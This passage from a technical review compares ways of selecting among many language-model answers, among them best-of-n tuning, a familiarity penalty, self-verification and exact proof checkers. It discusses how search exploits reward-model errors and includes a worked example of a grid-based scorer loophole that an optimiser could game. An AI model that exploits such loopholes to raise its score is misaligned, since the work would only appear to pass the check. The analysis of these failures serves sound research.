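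HedgeTune can also tune a softer selection rule, which returns each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). (This λ isn't the cutoff in pessimistic selection.) At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches plain best-of-n. The slope of average true quality with respect to λ is the covariance between score and true quality among the answers the rule chooses. λ should rise as long as higher scores still go with better answers in that group. Raising it past that point only selects for the evaluator's errors.

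A third rule, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of answers and returns the highest-scoring one. The average number of answers can be adjusted more finely than a whole-number n. For a given average score, the rule's KL divergence from the generator is within 0.007 of the smallest possible.

Khalaf and colleagues ran an artificial test in which the relation between score and quality was reversed for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about 50 samples onward, the tuned soft rule gave about 10% more true quality than plain best-of-n. With trained reward models, quality under the soft rule reached the peak of the curve and didn't fall afterwards. For a reward model that always preferred worse answers, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

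The main cost is labeling, and developers would use labels more efficiently if they labeled extra answers near the top of the ranking instead of relying on a random sample. At n = 100, 63% of the answers that best-of-n returns come from the top 1% of the ranking. A random sample of 1,000 answers includes only about ten from that range, and those ten largely determine the estimate.

A zero slope can also mark a low point instead of a peak. Estimating quality at several values of n from the same labels would distinguish the two. Using a single n for all questions is a compromise, because easy questions tend to peak at a much smaller n than hard ones.

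### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues' method, *caution*, lowers the score of answers unlike those the generator usually writes, because they expect the reward model to be least reliable on such answers.

One method penalizes unfamiliar answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity at one layer, training on the generator's ordinary answers, which need no labels. Its predictions should be good for similar answers and poor for unusual ones, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

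They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on three benchmarks with n up to 512. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
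| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduces the fall in accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. Yu and colleagues' figures show that at n = 512, GSM8K accuracy with caution is 1.5 points below its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with n.

The penalty alone (last column) doesn't measure whether an answer is good, but it scores within a point of the combined method on GSM8K and higher on the other two benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore comes from choosing typical answers, and the reward model adds little or does harm.

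Typical answers also tend to have the format that the automatic grading expects. In the laundry example, the penalty moved the wrong, badly formatted answer from first to 996th out of 1,000. On another question, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting, and grading answers regardless of format could show how much.

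The results depend on how familiarity is measured. When Yu and colleagues trained the network to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9% at any penalty strength, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. A more accurate predictor didn't help either. A full-sized predictor had about half the error of a lightweight one, but accuracy at the largest n was 80.2% instead of 82.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictor also predicting unusual answers well, so it stopped flagging them.

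The method takes roughly as much compute as scoring every answer a second time, and developers have to choose the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty weight of 0.2 gave only 72.5% at n = 512. The penalty also does not distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones, which is a serious limitation on problems that the generator usually gets wrong.

### Checking each answer more thoroughly

A system can also use part of its compute to judge the answers it already has. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, writes 200 answers to each question and then checks every answer 50 times. In each check, the model rewrites the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The system returns the answer with the highest share of yes verdicts. If the top three have nearly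 equal scores but disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

These are the numbers of questions answered correctly:

| Benchmark | One answer | Most common of 200 answers | 200 answers with self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 15 questions | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH, 500 questions | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math, 200 questions | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning, 140 questions | 63 | 75 | 97 |

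On one question from AIME, a school mathematics competition, only one of the 200 answers was right, and it passed 98% of its checks. The most common wrong answer appeared 124 times and scored 36%, while the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared 11 times and scored 76%.

In a large pool, a difference like this is useful only if each answer is checked many times. Suppose each of those 11 wrong answers has a 76% chance of passing any one check. With ten checks per answer, there is a 52% chance that at least one of them passes all ten. With 50 checks, the chance that at least one passes 49 or more is about 1 in 5,000. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved most when they increased both the number of answers and the number of checks.

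### Does a larger pool make verification more accurate?

Zhao and colleagues fixed the number of checks and looked only at questions for which the pool contained at least one correct answer. Accuracy on these questions rose with the size of the pool. They had expected a larger pool to make selection harder, since the verifier has more wrong answers to reject. They call the increase *implicit scaling* and suggest that a larger pool is more likely to include a clear and rigorous correct answer, which is easier to verify.

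This is consistent with the decline in best-of-n, though it looks like a counterexample. Zhao and colleagues left out the pairwise comparisons in this test, so the size of the pool didn't affect how the model checked any particular answer. The verifier didn't improve, but the pool contained better answers for it to find, which also happens in ordinary best-of-n whenever the top-scoring answers are mostly right.

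An invented example produces the same rise with a fixed verifier. Suppose 1% of answers are correct and rigorous, and the verifier ranks them first. Next come convincing wrong answers (20%), then correct but careless ones (9%), then everything else. Among pools with at least one correct answer, the system chooses correctly 25% of the time with 10 answers, 63% with 100 and 87% with 200. (With one answer it is always right, because the only answer in such a pool is correct.)

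If one answer in 1,000 is wrong but outscores even the rigorous ones, accuracy peaks at about 72% near 240 answers and falls to 37% by 1,000. A test that stopped at 200 answers would show only the rise.

Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200 candidates, while accuracy in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments didn't peak until about 400. Zhao and colleagues' AIME result also rests on at most seven questions, because the pool contained a correct answer to only 11 of the 15 and they excluded the four that a majority vote already got right. Their results refute the idea that more candidates must make selection harder, but don't establish that accuracy would keep rising beyond 200.

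Pairwise comparisons let extra answers improve the judging of earlier ones, because a disagreement between two answers can show the model where to look for an error. On MATH, self-verification got 457 questions right without comparisons and 467 with them, while a majority vote got 460.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that all this checking costs about $650 per AIME question at the prices of the time. A quick first round that discards weak answers lowers this to about $200, and using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks lowers it to $12. But with Flash as the checker, the system got 456 MATH questions right, fewer than a majority vote did without any checking.

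### Exact checkers

In formal mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof against fixed rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for such proofs. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 out of 42, in the silver-medal range, but took far longer than human contestants are allowed.

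An exact checker lets the system use correct answers that are extremely rare. If the generator writes a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 50,000. If the checker accepted just 0.1% of wrong proofs, it would accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one. By the formula for accept-or-reject verifiers, accuracy could then not exceed 9%, however long the search continued.

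A false positive requires either a flaw in the proof checker or a formal statement that doesn't match what its author meant. For example, a theorem might be about every real number x with x² < 0. No such number exists, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and a correct proof of it is worthless. More search makes this mistake more dangerous, because such a theorem is often the easiest to prove. But the error is in the statement, so a mathematician can look for it once before the search begins, instead of reading thousands of attempted proofs.

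*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* also notes the main limitation of this approach, which only works in fields with reliable evaluators. A proof checker can't test whether a translation is natural or a business plan is sensible.

### Program scorers with loopholes

A scorer written as ordinary code isn't learned, but search can still exploit its mistakes. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, repeatedly rewrites a program with language models and uses an automatic scorer to decide which versions are better. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple geometric example. The program proposes centres, and the scorer rejects badly formed output and scores the rest by the resulting radius. It may also subtract a small penalty for numerical instability.

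The verifier has to capture the whole problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a report on using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, concludes that the choice of verifier is critical to the quality of the results, and that a cleverly designed one is key to finding anything new.

A numerical shortcut can easily leave a loophole. Suppose the problem requires a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the scorer tests it at every multiple of 0.001. The function (x − 0.5002)(x − 0.5008) is positive at every tested point but negative between 0.5002 and 0.5008. A random function is unlikely to be negative only between tested points, but a search that gets a higher score for such functions may well find one. A finer grid would only make the gaps between points smaller, while an algebraic test of the function's minimum would close the loophole.

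Developers can keep the fast scorer during the search and apply an exact test to the final result. This prevents the system from returning an invalid construction, but the test may reject everything the search found if most of the search time went into improving constructions that rely on the loophole. The better fix is to run the exact test on promising candidates during the search, so that the search stops building on invalid ones.

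Even a perfect scorer verifies only what it tests. If a construction works for every size up to 50, someone still has to prove that it works for all sizes. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* leaves that proof to mathematicians, along with ensuring that the score reflects the intended problem.

### Stopping earlier or using more budget

We can test whether a method does more than stop the search earlier by comparing its result at a large budget with that of plain best-of-n at its best n. If the method only matches that result, developers could have got the same benefit by drawing fewer answers.

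HedgeTune finds the best n directly, so when it tunes plain best-of-n, it can do no better than best-of-n at that n. The soft rule reached the same peak in the reported tests with trained reward models. Choosing at random from the top answers has roughly the same guarantee as well-tuned best-of-n. These methods are still useful when developers don't know the best n or want to change n without retuning, but the extra samples soon stop improving the results.

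Pessimistic selection has a better worst-case guarantee than best-of-n when quality is a matter of degree, but so far this advantage is mostly theoretical. Yu and colleagues point out that, for most of the generators and reward models tested, the method struggled to beat plain best-of-n with the best choice of n.

On GSM8K, caution's accuracy at n = 512 was nearly two points above the reward model's best at any n. On the other two benchmarks, stopping at the right n would have worked better than caution, although developers would have needed labelled answers to find that n.

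Self-verification and exact checking can benefit from a larger search budget because they add information about the answers. With self-verification, accuracy was still rising at 200 answers and 50 checks per answer, but nobody has established how far the rise continues. With an exact checker and a correctly stated problem, more attempts never make the result worse, but they help only if the generator can produce a correct answer.
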